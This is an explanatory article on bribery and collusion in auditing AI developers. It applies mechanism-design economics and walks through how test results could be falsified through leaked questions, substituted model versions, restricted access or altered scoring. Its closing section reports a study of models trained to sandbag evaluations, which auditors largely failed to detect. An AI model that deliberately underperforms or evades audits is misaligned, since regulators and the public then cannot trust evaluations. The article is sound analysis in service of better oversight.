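# Collusion and third-party bribery in the auditing and certification of AI developers

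## The parties, what each of them knows, and what a bribe can buy

Collusion in auditing is a secret agreement in which an auditor is paid to report something other than what they found. In third-party bribery, the money comes from someone who gains from the report but is neither the firm nor its auditor. Both matter for AI regulation because a government that cannot test every advanced AI system itself has to rely on what AI companies tell it or on what paid auditors find.

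Most of the theory comes from the economics of regulation, which economists developed without AI in mind. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Jean Tirole* (2014), lists models of capture among the main advances of the economist Jean Tirole and his co-author Jean-Jacques Laffont. Capture means collusion between a regulatory agency and the firms it regulates, which were typically owners of water mains, railroad tracks or power lines. An AI auditor has roughly the same role as the agency in those models. The economists' results are theorems, so they apply to AI developers only as far as their assumptions do. Evidence about how bribes work in practice comes largely from other industries, and applying it to AI also requires an argument.

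### Four parties

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020) made an early proposal for private oversight of AI with three main actors. Governments would set the outcomes, private regulators would compete to sell regulatory services, and the companies and agencies building or deploying AI would have to buy those services. They listed capture and collusion among the risks. Third-party bribery requires another actor, an outside party who neither sells the oversight nor has to buy it.

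The regulator sets the requirements and acts on the reports, but it sees the least of any party. In *The Economics of Regulating AI*, the economist Roland Fryer (2026) describes this as a problem of asymmetric information. A regulator often cannot observe a developer's true costs, motives or daily conduct, and the developer knows this and behaves strategically. Laffont and Tirole's basic model, as simplified by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, formalises the gap. A firm's realised cost is C = β − e, where β is what production would cost if the manager made no effort to save, and e is the saving from effort. The regulator sees only C, so if the cost is 8, it cannot tell whether the firm has β = 10 and a manager who worked hard (e = 2), or β = 8 and a manager who made no effort (e = 0).

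The developer is the AI company being regulated, audited or certified. It knows what it spent and how its systems performed in internal tests, and it has the best idea of what it could have spent. But according to a blog summary of Fryer's article, *WSJ Opinion*, some companies do not know how risky they are, such as startups still learning about their own systems.

An auditor is any outside party that tests or inspects the developer and reports the result, whether or not a certificate follows. The term covers hired testing laboratories and independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that a government licenses to check AI developers against public safety goals. How much an auditor can learn depends on its access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts audits into four assurance levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely on information the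 company supplies and can mainly assess the properties of a particular system. Only at level four, the highest, could they rule out materially significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues judge that current audits reach level one at most and that levels three and four are not yet feasible. An honest auditor today can therefore repeat a developer's lie without knowing it.

The outside party is a person or firm that gains or loses from the report but is not subject to the regulator's rules or contracts. It knows its own stake, which is the amount it would gain if the regulator accepted the false report. It may also know a lot about the developer. For example, an investor with a board seat hears about delays, and a cloud provider can see how much computing power a customer uses. The regulator does not know the stake and may not know that the party exists.

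That a regulator "cannot observe everyone" can thus mean two things. It may lack capacity: Clark and Hadfield stress how limited public funds are, and a regulator with staff for three full inspections a year cannot inspect ten developers. It can still choose the three at random and impose heavy fines, which gives the other seven a reason to comply. The regulator may also lack reach, which is the harder problem, because an outside party files no reports with it, holds no licence and signs no agreement with it. Even if the regulator inspected all ten developers, it would be no better able to observe an investor behind one of them. A criminal law against bribery may cover that investor, but a prosecutor would first have to find the payment.

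### Two lies, and two people to pay

A bribe can buy a false statement of cost or a false test result. The two need separate treatment because different people control them.

A developer misstates its cost when, for example, it tells the regulator that a safeguard is more expensive than it is. The developer gains from the lie when the regulator's demands or payments depend on the figure, as with a subsidy for safety work, an exemption on grounds of expense or a later deadline. The Nobel Prize website's *The Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences in Memory of Alfred Nobel for 2007* explains that a regulator of pollution has to hold companies that claim high clean-up costs to a low level of activity, because otherwise every company would make the same claim. The developer is the natural person to bribe for this lie because it knows its costs best, though an auditor who examines the books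 could also take money to overlook the inflated figure.

A false test result misdescribes how a system behaves. For example, an auditor might report that a model refuses to help with cyberattacks when it complied in testing, or the reverse. What a bribe can buy depends on the kind of evidence the auditor holds. Hard information is evidence that the auditor can hide but not forge, so a bribe buys silence. Soft information is a report that nobody can verify, so the auditor can invent it and a bribe can buy any result the payer wants.

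A bribe can also buy an auditor's agreement not to look for problems. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes agreements to misreport what an inspection found from agreements, made beforehand, not to monitor. An AI auditor who had made the second kind of agreement might run few tests, or skip the ones most likely to reveal a problem. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can already influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information, so an outsider who sees a narrow audit has only weak evidence of a bribe.

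A false test result can come from the auditor, who falsifies the report, or from the developer, who gives an honest auditor a doctored log or a specially prepared version of the system. In the second case, the person responsible may be a single employee acting against the company. A briber who wants the company to fail is more likely to work through such an employee.

### Who might pay

A side payment is anything of value given secretly to alter a report. The developer is the obvious payer, but other parties usually have a stake in the report too.

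| Possible payer | What it stands to gain | Report it might want | Form the payment might take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | An earlier release, less spending on safeguards | A pass; an overstated cost | Cash, repeat business, a future job for the auditor |
| Investor in the developer | A higher valuation or a successful share sale | A pass | Cash, equity, funding for the auditor's firm |
| Cloud or chip supplier | Continued sales of computing | A pass; an overstated cost, where a subsidy pays for computing | Discounted computing |
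| Large customer | Uninterrupted use of a product it has built on | A pass | New contracts |
| Rival developer | A competitor's delay or failure | A fail | Cash, a job offer to an auditor or employee |
| Foreign state | A setback for another country's developers, or access to a system that an honest report would have kept back | A fail or a pass | Cash or business through an intermediary |

These are motives, inferred from who would gain. None of the rows is a documented AI case.

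A future job can work as a bribe without anyone promising it aloud. De Chiara and Schwarz, in a theoretical paper on the revolving door between regulators and firms, argue that the revolving door publicly signals a firm's commitment to reward leniency, and so makes collusion easier to sustain. Their model covers regulators, but an auditor hoping for a job at a developer is in a similar position. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in both directions, mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, and standard terms of engagement that keep companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. These rules are better suited to a developer's dealings with its auditor than to an outside party's. Unless disclosure also covers the developer's investors, suppliers and rivals, an auditor could comply fully while sharing an interest with one of them.

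Payers can also pool their money. Suppose, with invented figures, that an auditor would want at least $30 million to falsify a result, given the fine and the career at risk. The developer's stake is $20 million, so it cannot profitably pay. An investor with a stake of $25 million cannot either. Their joint stake, the sum of the stakes of everyone who can contribute to the bribe, is $45 million, and together they can. A regulator who set the auditor's penalties with only the developer in mind would have thought the scheme safe. (A rival who wants a fail does not add to this sum, but may finance a bribe of its own in the other direction.)

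### The basic concepts, in a village

*Mechanism Design Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007), a survey of how to design rules for people with private information, mentions farmers who must share the cost of an irrigation system. Suppose a canal costs 100 and is worth 40 to Ana, 40 to Ben and 30 to Carl. The village should build it, since the total value is 110, but each farmer alone knows his or her own figure.

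The participation constraint requires that nobody be worse off joining a scheme and obeying it than staying out. An equal split violates this constraint because Carl would pay 33 for something worth 30 to him.

Incentive compatibility requires that telling the truth be in each person's own interest. Fees in proportion to stated benefit fail this test, since everyone would understate their benefit. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves found a rule that passes. The village builds the canal if the stated benefits add up to more than the cost, and each farmer pays the cost minus the total benefit stated by the others. Ana pays 100 − 70 = 30 if the canal is built, whatever benefit she states. If she states 25, the total falls to 95 and she loses a canal that would have left her 10 better off. If she states more than her true benefit of 40, her fee stays the same. The same reasoning holds for Ben,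 who pays 30, and Carl, who pays 20. The fees total 80, so the village treasury has to cover the remaining 20, a known drawback of the rule.

An information rent is the extra profit that a regulator must leave a firm so that it reports its private information truthfully. For example, a householder may need a repair that costs a quick plumber 60 and a slow one 100, without being able to tell which kind she is hiring. To be sure that either would take the job, she has to offer 100. A quick plumber then keeps 40 as an information rent.

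A side contract is a secret agreement to exchange a side payment for a false report. The Clarke–Groves rule gives no farmer a reason to lie alone, but two can profit by colluding. Ben can pay Ana 5 to state 50 instead of 40. Her fee stays at 30 while his falls from 30 to 20, so each is 5 better off. Carl's fee also falls by 10, and the treasury loses another 20.

A scheme is collusion-proof if no group of participants can gain by a side contract. The village could set fixed fees of 37, 37 and 26 and build only if all three farmers agree. No farmer's statement could then lower a neighbour's fee, and at these valuations no group could gain by a side contract. However, the village would have to guess suitable fees in advance.

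An outsider can also offer a bribe. Suppose the canal costs 120, which is more than it is worth, and the contractor who would dig it expects a profit of 20. Under the Clarke–Groves rule, he pays Ana 12 to state a value of 55. This raises the stated total to 125, so the village builds the canal. Ana's fee is 120 − 70 = 50, which is 10 more than the canal is worth to her, but the bribe leaves her 2 ahead. The contractor keeps 8 of his profit. The village's rules don't constrain him because he states no value and owes no fee.

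AI proposals that sort developers by their own choices have the same weakness. As *WSJ Opinion* summarises Fryer's idea, a developer could choose either full openness to a certified auditor with light compliance duties, or no openness with strict liability (liability without proof of fault). A risky developer would be expected to choose strict liability, because an audit would reveal the risk. But if the auditor would hide the risk for a bribe, the audited option becomes attractive to risky developers too.

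### The collusion-proofness principle

To find the best scheme, a regulator would seem to need to consider every set of rules and every bribe that those rules might provoke. The revelation principle solves a similar problem for people acting alone. If one set of rules achieves an outcome in equilibrium, even with people lying, another set can achieve the same outcome with everyone telling the truth. For example, if Ana would report 10 less than her true figure under the old rules, the new rules subtract 10 from the true figure she reports.

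The collusion-proofness principle extends this argument to groups. Under its conditions, the regulator loses nothing by considering only schemes in which nobody wants to bribe. Suppose that under some scheme Ben would pay Ana 5 to state 50 instead of her honest 40. The village can write new rules under which stating 40 has the consequences that stating 50 had before, and Ben openly pays Ana 5. Everyone ends up where the bribe would have left them, and Ben and Ana have nothing to arrange in secret. The same can be done for any scheme with bribes.

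Laffont and Martimort (2000), in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, proved a version of this for a setting much like the canal, a public good whose users have private and positively correlated valuations. Their principle is "weak" because signing no side contract need only be one equilibrium of the bargaining among the users. They also showed that the best scheme meeting this condition is less efficient than the best one the regulator could use if the users were unable to collude.

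The rewriting step assumes that the regulator can make official every payment the colluders would have made, and this assumption can fail in third-party bribery. The village can move 5 from Ben to Ana because both belong to the scheme. It can give Ana the contractor's 12, but it has no way to collect the 12 from him. When an outside party is involved, a regulator therefore cannot assume that the principle holds, and the money to match the bribe may have to come from its own budget.

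## Paying a developer to misstate its costs

A developer can profit by overstating what safety work costs, and an outside party who wants less of that work can profit by paying the developer to overstate it. In the early 1980s, economists worked out how a regulator can deal with the developer's own incentive to overstate costs. Their solution does not include bribes, but it gives the amount a regulator already pays for honest reporting, and a briber has to offer more than that.

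### A menu for a firm with secret costs

Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, derived an optimal policy for regulating a monopoly whose costs the regulator does not know. The firm reports its cost, and the report determines both the price it may charge and the subsidy it receives. The policy maximises a weighted sum of consumers' surplus and the firm's profit, while ensuring that the firm neither makes a loss nor gains by misreporting. The model has only two players, the regulator and the firm, and no side payments.

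The regulator can reach the same result by publishing the list of prices and subsidies, which economists call a menu of contracts, and letting the firm choose. This works when firms with different costs prefer different contracts, so that the regulator can infer a firm's cost from its choice.

Suppose a regulator pays a developer to carry out a programme of safety work. The full programme costs a low-cost developer $20 million and a high-cost developer $60 million, and half the programme costs half as much. The regulator cannot tell which kind of developer it faces. If it demands the full programme from everyone, it has to pay $60 million, and a low-cost developer keeps $40 million as profit.

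Suppose the regulator instead offers 30 for half the programme and 40 for all of it. A high-cost developer breaks even on the half programme and would lose 20 on the full one, so it chooses half. A low-cost developer could claim high costs, do half the programme for 10 and keep 20. The regulator must therefore let it keep at least 20 for doing the full programme, which is why the full programme pays 40 and leaves the low-cost developer an information rent of 20.

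The regulator asks high-cost developers for less work to make their contract less tempting to a low-cost developer. Each tenth of the programme dropped from the high-cost contract cuts the rent by 4. Dropping the whole programme would eliminate the rent, but high-cost developers would then do no safety work. The best compromise depends on how common each kind of developer is, which a regulator of a new technology may know little about. Guo and Shmaya (2025) therefore studied the same problem for a regulator who wants a policy that works "fairly well" in all circumstances, without relying on estimated probabilities.

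### What an outside party adds to the price

Suppose an outside party, perhaps a customer whose own product would launch late, loses 30 if the developer does the full programme and proportionally less if it does only part. A false high-cost report halves the work and saves the outside party 15, so it will pay up to 15 for one. A low-cost developer that lies would then collect 20 from the half-programme contract and 15 from the briber. To keep it honest, the regulator has to pay 55 for the full programme, which raises the developer's rent from 20 to 35. The regulator pays this to every low-cost developer, including those that nobody would have tried to bribe.

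There is a limit to how far the regulator can raise this payment, as the illustrative figures below show.

| Outside party's loss from the full programme | Largest bribe it would pay | Payment needed for the full programme | Low-cost developer's rent | High-cost developer's profit if it claims low costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 20 | −20 |
| 30 | 15 | 55 | 35 | −5 |
| 40 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
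| 50 | 25 | 65 | 45 | 5 |

Once the loss exceeds 40, the full programme pays more than 60 and high-cost developers want that contract too. The regulator can no longer tell the two types apart without audits. Raising both payments doesn't help, because a developer's choice depends only on the difference between them. That difference must be at least 10 plus the bribe to keep a low-cost developer honest, and at most 30 to keep a high-cost developer honest. Requiring some other fraction of the programme instead of half doesn't help either. With a loss of 40, a low-cost developer and its briber together lose 60 from the full programme, the same amount it costs a high-cost developer. With a larger loss, the pair is more reluctant to do the work than a high-cost developer is.

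The menu stops being useful before that point. Without bribery, a low-cost developer earns 20 less rent under the menu than under a flat offer of 60 for the full programme. This saving falls to 5 when the outside loss is 30 and to zero when it is 40, even though high-cost developers still do only half the work.

These results assume that developers must be honest even when nobody bribes them. Without that requirement, and with an outside loss of 50, the outside party would pay a high-cost developer to turn down the full programme, and the two types would separate. But the regulator would be relying on payments that it could neither see nor enforce. The example also assumes that a developer must take one of the two contracts. If it could refuse both, the outside party would pay a high-cost developer up to 15 to do no safety work at all, and the regulator would have to offer 45 for half the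 programme and 70 for all of it.

The outside party may also be unable to tell which developers have low costs. If half have low costs, it would waste half its bribes on developers who would report high costs anyway, so it would offer at most 7.5, and a rent of 27.5 would be enough.

Several outside parties may have a stake, and they may disagree. Bernheim and Whinston (1986) modelled a single decision-maker who is offered "rewards or bribes" by several parties with conflicting interests. If each party's offers reflect how much more it values one outcome than another, the decision-maker chooses the outcome with the highest total value to itself and the payers. In the cost example, an insurer that would gain 12 from the full programme would pay up to 6 for an honest report, and the rent could fall from 35 to 29. But members of the public, who may gain the most from safety work, are unlikely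 to organise a payment, and the total excludes anyone who makes no offer.

*Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) matches third-party bribery more closely. It studies an outsider who bribes people reporting their beliefs to a decision-maker. A rational briber gives up when bribes cost more than they are worth, so the decision-maker can stop bribery by paying enough for honest reports. The budget needed depends on what the briber stands to gain and how sharply the decision responds to the reports. If the budget is too small, every payment scheme must sometimes fail. The paper describes a scheme that in effect succeeds when the budget is large enough.

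This suggests another defence, making the decision depend less on any one report, but that makes things worse in the cost example. If the regulator asked high-cost developers for three-quarters of the programme instead of half, a false report would save the outside party only 7.5. But a low-cost developer could then make 30 by lying without any bribe, so the total rent would rise from 35 to 37.5.

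Even occasional audits are more effective. Suppose the regulator audits a tenth of high-cost reports, an audit always reveals the true cost, and the fine for a false report is 100. The expected fine is 10, so the rent can fall from 35 to 25. The regulator can also separate the two types until the outside party's loss reaches 60, rather than 40. This assumes that the developer can pay the fine and that the auditor is honest, but a low-cost developer whose false report was audited would pay the auditor almost 100 to confirm it.

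### Padding the bill

In the example, the regulator fixes its payments in advance and never sees what the developer spends. If the regulator reimbursed spending instead, the developer could engage in cost padding, which means charging the regulator for spending that benefits the firm rather than the regulated work. For instance, a developer with a subsidy for safety testing might bill the regulator for the computing it uses to train its next product.

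*Cost Padding, Auditing and Collusion* (Laffont and Tirole, 1992) analyses how padding affects the "power" of a contract, which is the share of each extra dollar of cost that the firm bears itself. A contract that refunds every cost has no power, and a fixed-price contract has full power. Suppose a developer values a dollar of padded computing at 50 cents. If the regulator refunds 80 cents of each dollar, the padding costs the developer 20 cents and leaves it 30 cents ahead. Under a fixed price, it would pay the whole dollar and lose 50 cents. Laffont and Tirole conclude that a regulator who cannot audit for padding has to use fixed-price contracts. With perfect audits, the regulator can refund a larger share of costs, and with imperfect audits, the best contract lies between the two.

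Their model does include side payments from the firm to its auditor, and the effect on the best contract is ambiguous. A high-powered contract gives the firm less reason to pad its costs, so it has less to hide. But the contract also leaves the firm a higher rent, which makes it more willing to pay to suppress evidence of padding. When the auditor monitors the firm's effort to save money, honest monitoring limits the firm's rent, which lets the regulator offer stronger incentives. Collusion undermines this benefit, and Laffont and Tirole find that in this case it always lowers the power of the best contract.

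In this model, nobody outside the firm and its auditor pays a bribe, but in practice a supplier could. Suppose a cloud provider invoices a developer 13 for safety computing worth 10 and secretly returns 2. If the regulator refunds the whole invoice, the developer gains 2, the provider gains 1 and the regulator loses 3. Under a fixed price, the developer would have to pay the extra 3 itself to get 2 back. A fixed price therefore lets the regulator defeat this scheme without even knowing that the supplier exists. But it does not stop a developer from lying about its costs while the regulator is setting the price.

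### Bribe-proof rules and why they are rare

Schummer (2000), in *Manipulation through Bribes*, asked which rules can withstand bribery between participants. The rules he studied turn everyone's reported valuations into an outcome and a set of payments. A rule is bribe-proof if nobody can gain by lying alone and nobody can pay one other participant to lie in a way that leaves both better off. The bribery condition covers only pairs in which one member lies, yet Schummer proved that when people's valuations can vary continuously and widely enough, the only bribe-proof rules are constant, meaning they produce the same result whatever anyone reports.

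To see why, suppose that in the cost example the full programme can cost a developer any amount between 20 and 60, and that the regulator pays 30 for half the programme and 50 for all of it. A developer with a full cost of 40 is indifferent, because the second half of the work costs it 20 and earns it 20. A developer with a cost of 39.8 prefers the full programme, but only by 0.1, so an outside party that would save 15 can buy its false report for slightly more than 0.1. If the regulator raises the payment for the full programme, developers become indifferent at a higher cost, and the outside party bribes a developer near that cost instead. The menu in the original example could prevent bribes only because no developer had a cost between 20 and 60.

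Schummer's briber is a participant in the scheme, but the argument also applies to an outside party, since the briber needs only money and a stake in the outcome. Schummer also assumes that the briber and the liar trust each other completely, which he presents as the worst case for the rule's designer. The result holds even if only a small fraction of the bribe reaches the person who lies.

Later work has strengthened the case against such rules. Mizukami (2003), in *On the constancy of bribe-proof solutions*, reached the same conclusion under weaker conditions. *Bribing and Signalling in Second Price*, a paper on auctions, found that simple bribes can cause collusion even when bidders do not know each other's valuations. A briber's ignorance can make a bribe less profitable, as in the cost example, but a regulator cannot count on it to prevent bribery.

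One solution is to remove the briber's motive. Schummer gives the example of two neighbouring offices, one with a noisy air conditioner that does 1 unit of harm to the person in the other. A rule requiring the owner to pay the neighbour 1 whenever it runs is bribe-proof, because the neighbour no longer cares whether it is on. A regulator could likewise pay the outside party 15 whenever a low-cost developer does the full programme. That would cost no more than raising the developer's rent from 20 to 35, and it would work even if costs could take any value. But the regulator would have to know who the outside party was and how much it stood to lose, and anyone could ask for compensation by claiming a loss.

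Other exceptions depend on special preferences or costs. Suppose a group has to pick a point on a line, and the rule picks the median of the members' reported favourites. Each member loses a dollar for every unit between the chosen point and his or her true favourite. Any lie that moves the result by one unit costs the liar a dollar and gains no other member more than a dollar, so no bribe is worthwhile. If the group can choose only whole numbers, the rule is no longer bribe-proof, because a median member who is almost indifferent between 1 and 2 will switch from one to the other for a very small bribe. The rule would also fail against an outsider who lost more per unit than the members, for example five dollars.

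Mihalák, Penna and Widmayer (2018), in *Bribeproof mechanisms for two-values domains*, found another exception when a scheme divides work among firms whose cost per unit is either low or high. They pay every firm the same fixed amount per unit, for example one halfway between the two costs. For that midpoint price, the scheme is bribe-proof if no firm's report can change another firm's workload by more than it changes its own. Suppose a regulator needs one of two developers to run a shared safety test that costs either 20 or 60, and pays 40 to whichever runs it. If both have low costs, the job is worth 20 to either of them, so neither can gain by paying the other to step aside. (A separate flat fee can protect high-cost developers from a loss.)

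Mihalák and colleagues also show that this result does not extend far. One of their problems is to find the cheapest route through a network in which a different firm owns each link. No bribe-proof rule exists for this problem in general once costs can take three values, and even with two values no rule can withstand coalitions of three or more. The third member could easily be an outside party. Suppose, in the shared-test example, that a supplier would earn 1 more if the second developer ran the test. The first developer claims high costs and gives up a profit of 20, the second gains that 20 and pays it back to the first, and the three share the supplier's extra 1.

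### Outsiders who act rather than pay

An outside party can also disrupt a contract without bribing anyone. Li (2026), in *Contracting against a Non-contractible Outsider*, models a principal, such as a regulator, who offers a contract to one agent while an outsider makes a decision that affects the agent's profit. The principal cannot pay the outsider or bind it to a contract. The outsider makes no payments, so the model does not cover bribery. Li's concern is that the agent may refuse the contract because of what it expects the outsider to do.

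One of his applications is a government that can subsidise a domestic firm but has no control over a foreign competitor. As an example, take his demand and cost functions and scale profits so that each firm earns 72 without a subsidy. The government offers the domestic firm a subsidy to increase its output by half, and the firm can accept or carry on as before. The foreign firm's best response to the increase would be to cut its own output by a quarter. If the domestic firm expects this cut, a subsidy of just over 9 is enough to persuade it to accept. If it expects the foreign firm's output to stay the same, it needs more than 18. With a subsidy between these amounts, either expectation can prove correct, so the domestic firm may expand while its competitor cuts output, or both may keep their output unchanged.

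Li's solution is to also offer subsidies for intermediate increases. The domestic firm does not end up choosing them, but they make it unprofitable for the firm to make no increase, and they lower the cost of guaranteeing the full increase to about 13.5. A regulator that paid an AI developer to delay a release for safety work could have a similar problem, since the developer might demand more if it expected a foreign rival to use the delay to get ahead. If that rival could also bribe the developer, Li's contracts would not be enough, because they address only the rival's reaction.

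### Where a cost claim matters in AI regulation

Fryer brought the idea of a menu to AI in the *Wall Street Journal* in March 2026. He says he works with companies that dropped hiring algorithms because of legal risk, although the algorithms gave more meritocratic results than human judgment alone. As *WSJ Opinion* summarises his argument, uniform rules of this kind generate paperwork without revealing which companies are risky. He instead proposes the choice described earlier between an audited track and a strict-liability track, where penalties would match the social cost of any harm. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) uses the same basic framework, in which the regulator designs the rules and model providers are the agents with private information.

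Fryer's tracks sort developers by risk rather than cost, and a developer's choice of track takes the place of a report. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that the light duties on the audited track cost 3, that strict liability would cost a safe developer 5 and a risky one 50 on average, and that an audit would cost a risky developer a further 80 by exposing it. Safe developers then choose the audit and risky ones choose liability. But an outside party, such as a supplier that did not want an auditor to read its contracts, could pay a safe developer slightly more than 2 to choose liability. This small bribe would make the choice of track less informative. The summary of Fryer's proposal does not discuss side payments, but it does mention that the design becomes harder when a developer's conduct is hidden as well as its type.

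Neither track reimburses a developer's costs, and AI regulators rarely do so, which limits how far the results on cost reports apply. A regulator with no budget for this can't raise a developer's rent from 20 to 35 in cash, although it could offer something else of value, such as faster approval. *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers* (Amador and Bagwell, 2022) studies Baron and Myerson's problem for a regulator who cannot pay or charge the firm. Under certain conditions the best policy is a price cap, and the best cap can be so low that high-cost firms leave the market. The nearest equivalent in AI would be one safety standard for all developers, whatever costs they report. Developers would then gain nothing by misreporting their costs, but some with high costs might have to withdraw.

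Several existing rules work this way. Fryer mentions New York's RAISE Act, which requires developers of "frontier" systems to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and the EU AI Act, which sets penalties of up to 7% of global revenue. A developer can't escape the 72-hour deadline by showing that reporting is expensive, and the maximum EU penalty depends on revenue, not compliance costs. Nobody has much reason to pay a developer to misstate its costs under provisions like these. A false claim is worth paying for where it can earn a subsidy, an exemption or a lighter duty, and the clearest examples are in proposals rather than laws.

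Subsidies are the closest match to the theory. *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, a summary of joint work with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, compares a discount on inputs to safety research with a subsidy on all of a developer's spending, paid only if an auditor finds that the developer's plans meet a safety threshold. It concludes that the threshold subsidy can be significantly more effective in both cost and resulting safety. The summary does not consider bribery, which could weaken this advantage. Suppose a developer spends 200, the rate is 10% under either scheme, and its plans fall 5 short of the threshold. If it passes off 5 of ordinary spending as safety research, it gains 0.5 under the discount but 20 under the threshold subsidy. The threshold subsidy therefore gives the developer, and any supplier or investor who would share the money, a much larger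 reason to pay for a false audit.

Exemptions could create a similar market. The International Center for Law & Economics has proposed that US agencies use waivers, pilot programmes and conditional approvals to permit AI deployment, citing the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004 as a precedent. If an agency granted waivers to developers who found a rule too expensive, an outside party who wanted the rule relaxed could pay a developer to exaggerate its estimate of the cost of complying. If a duty applied only to developers who spent more than a certain amount, a developer just above the threshold would instead want to understate its spending.

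Other proposals would lighten developers' duties in return for evidence about safety. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting developers opt in to certification by private bodies and receive protection from tort liability when customers misuse their models. A developer could gain this protection through a false certificate, but not by misstating its costs.

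Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, go further and base the decision to release a system on trials. In their model, developers are more optimistic than the rest of society about the harm their systems may do, and the regulator cannot observe their expectations. A tax on harm therefore fails to produce the best outcome. Instead, the regulator either approves a system immediately or orders a trial with a set number of users and then decides whether to allow full release. The regulator does not need to ask the developer about its costs or expectations. However, the model has no side payments, and a successful trial produces a public signal that nobody can falsify. In practice, the developer or a paid auditor would have to run the trial and report the results, and an outside party could try to bribe either of them.

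## Paying for a false test result

Many people contribute to a test result, whereas only the developer can make a claim about its own costs. The developer's employees supply the model, auditors choose and run the tests, and somebody marks the answers and edits the report. An outside party who wants a false result could pay any of them.

### What a false certificate is worth

Suppose a developer needs an auditor's certificate to release a model, and the model should fail the audit. In this invented example, a false certificate is worth $40 million to the developer, which could release the model now instead of spending months repairing it. It is worth $60 million to an outside party, such as a cloud provider that would sell the computing needed to run the model, so the two have a joint stake of $100 million.

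If an auditor who lied could expect to lose 50 in fines and future business, the developer's 40 would not be enough to bribe it, but the outside party could pay 50 alone. Together, as in the earlier example, the two could bribe any auditor whose price is below 100. A regulator that counted only the developer's 40 might therefore be satisfied with a penalty that is too low.

Each stake is the difference in value between passing now and what would otherwise happen. If the developer could repair the model and pass honestly in six months, a false certificate would be worth six months of sales, not the whole value of the model. Faster repairs and retests would therefore make bribery less attractive. If the delay fell to three months and the stakes fell in proportion, the joint stake would be 50.

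The price of a false certificate also depends on how many people have to take part. Suppose each person would want a bribe of 30. If one person can change the result without anyone else noticing, the total is 30. If three have to cooperate, it is 90, which the developer and the outside party could profitably pay together but not alone. If four have to cooperate, it is 120, which is too much even for the two together.

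### From choosing a test to publishing the report

An auditor first decides which risks to test for, which questions or tasks to use and what score counts as a pass. A bribed auditor could choose tests that miss the model's real dangers, or set a pass mark that the model is sure to reach. The signs would be a certificate that claims more than the tests support, or a pass mark that changed after the first results came in. Outsiders can spot this change only if the auditor filed a plan beforehand. Someone could also leak the questions to the developer. A model trained on them would do well on those questions but worse on new ones of the same kind. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has launched a programme that evaluates models on blind datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Blind datasets should make leaks less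 of a problem.

The auditor then needs the model itself, and a bribed employee of the developer could supply a version that behaves better than the one customers will use. The two versions would have different digital fingerprints, which are short codes computed from a file that change if the file changes, but a routine update after the test would also change the fingerprint. Versions have also differed with no sign of a bribe, as when Meta gave Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, a different version of its Llama 4 model optimised for human preference. BetaKit's *Cohere Labs head calls “unreliable” AI leaderboard rankings a “crisis” in the field* quotes the ranking's operator, LM Arena, as saying that Meta's conduct "did not match what we expect from model providers".

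The developer also decides how much of the model's workings the auditor can see, and for how long. A bribed employee could restrict this access, and a bribed auditor could accept limits that an honest one would have challenged. Either would leave a gap between the access the auditor needed and what it got. Several evaluation organisations disclose such gaps under a voluntary standard called AEF-1, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). One of them, the non-profit SecureBio, reported that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to test the Astra model before release, although under the standard an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and then received only four days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice. Because evaluations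 are so often rushed, a lack of time is weak evidence of a bribe.

An auditor may give a model the same task many times during a test because its answers vary. A bribed auditor could make little effort to bring out dangerous behaviour, or repeat a failed test until the model passed. Complete logs would show the extra runs, and a computing bill too large for the reported number of runs would suggest some logs were missing. But the developer may control the logs. After agents powered by OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the non-profits METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, after pointing out gaps in the data, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

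Whoever marks the model's answers could be bribed to mark harmful ones as harmless, or to discard them as technical faults. Suppose a model passes if at most 10 of its 200 answers are harmful, and the true number is 14. The scorer then has to change only four marks. A colleague who rechecks 20 answers at random has about a 35% chance of seeing at least one of the four, and would have to recheck 87 for a 90% chance. Even if the colleague disputes a mark, the scorer could call it a difference of opinion.

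Larger discrepancies are easier to find. In 2024 the chief executive of HyperWrite, an AI writing start-up, claimed that its Reflection 70B model beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on every benchmark tested. Outside testers could not reproduce the results, and he apologised five days later, as IBM recounts. The testers could try only because they had access to the model, and outsiders often have no access to a model awaiting certification.

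At the last step, the published report, a bribed auditor could leave out failures or soften the conclusions. Comparing the report with the test plan and earlier drafts would show what had been removed, but some omissions are legitimate. In advice summarised by the UK's AI Security Institute, the Canadian AI Safety Institute favours maximum transparency but would let evaluators withhold details that others could misuse, such as data on chemical or biological hazards. Developers also want to protect trade secrets. Reuters saw a contract under which an evaluator could not publish confidential information without the developer's consent. OpenAI says it redacts confidential information as standard practice, but evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

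Many evaluation reports leave out facts readers need to judge them. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems, some by developers and some by outside organisations. Seventeen gave no information about how the evaluators were chosen or paid, and 13 gave none about the evaluators' access and resources.

### What an auditor has to see

Honest auditors can miss tampering even when they are looking for it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), one team trained some of five models to underperform on tests, and another team tried to identify them. The second team classified one of the five models correctly, and two when it could also train the models. Both results are worse than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

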